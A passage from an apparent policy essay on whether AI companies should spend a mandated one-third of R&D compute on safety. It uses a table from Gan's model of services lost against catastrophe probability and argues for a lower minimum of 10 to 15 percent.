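Gan's model comes closest to showing what a one-third minimum would do. The table assumes a constant safety share, with all the extra compute taken from customers. The one-third row applies his formulas to a case he doesn't report.

| Services customers lose over 18 months | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of R&D compute | Probability of catastrophe |
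|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 15% | 23% | 58% |
| 25.5% | 25% | 33% | 46% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 38% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 48% | 31% |

A third of R&D compute is a reasonable choice in this model if society is willing to give up about a quarter of AI services for 18 months. A lower share makes sense for someone who would give up only a tenth of those services, and a higher share for someone who would give up a third. The probability falls steadily as the share rises, with no jump at one-third and no sign that spending more stops helping.

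The early-spending rule begins with more than a third of compute in safety, but that is a share of all compute rather than of R&D, and it lasts only for the first part of the period. Jones's results are shares of GDP and range from zero to well over 15 percent. Jensen and colleagues don't recommend a share, and the scientists who called for one-third didn't calculate that figure.

The case for a minimum above current spending is stronger than the case for any particular number. If Anthropic's 6 percent is typical, a minimum of 10 or 15 percent of R&D compute would require a large increase, and companies could probably find enough researchers for it sooner than for a minimum of one third. A government could raise the minimum if the additional research proved useful, or move the money elsewhere if it didn't.
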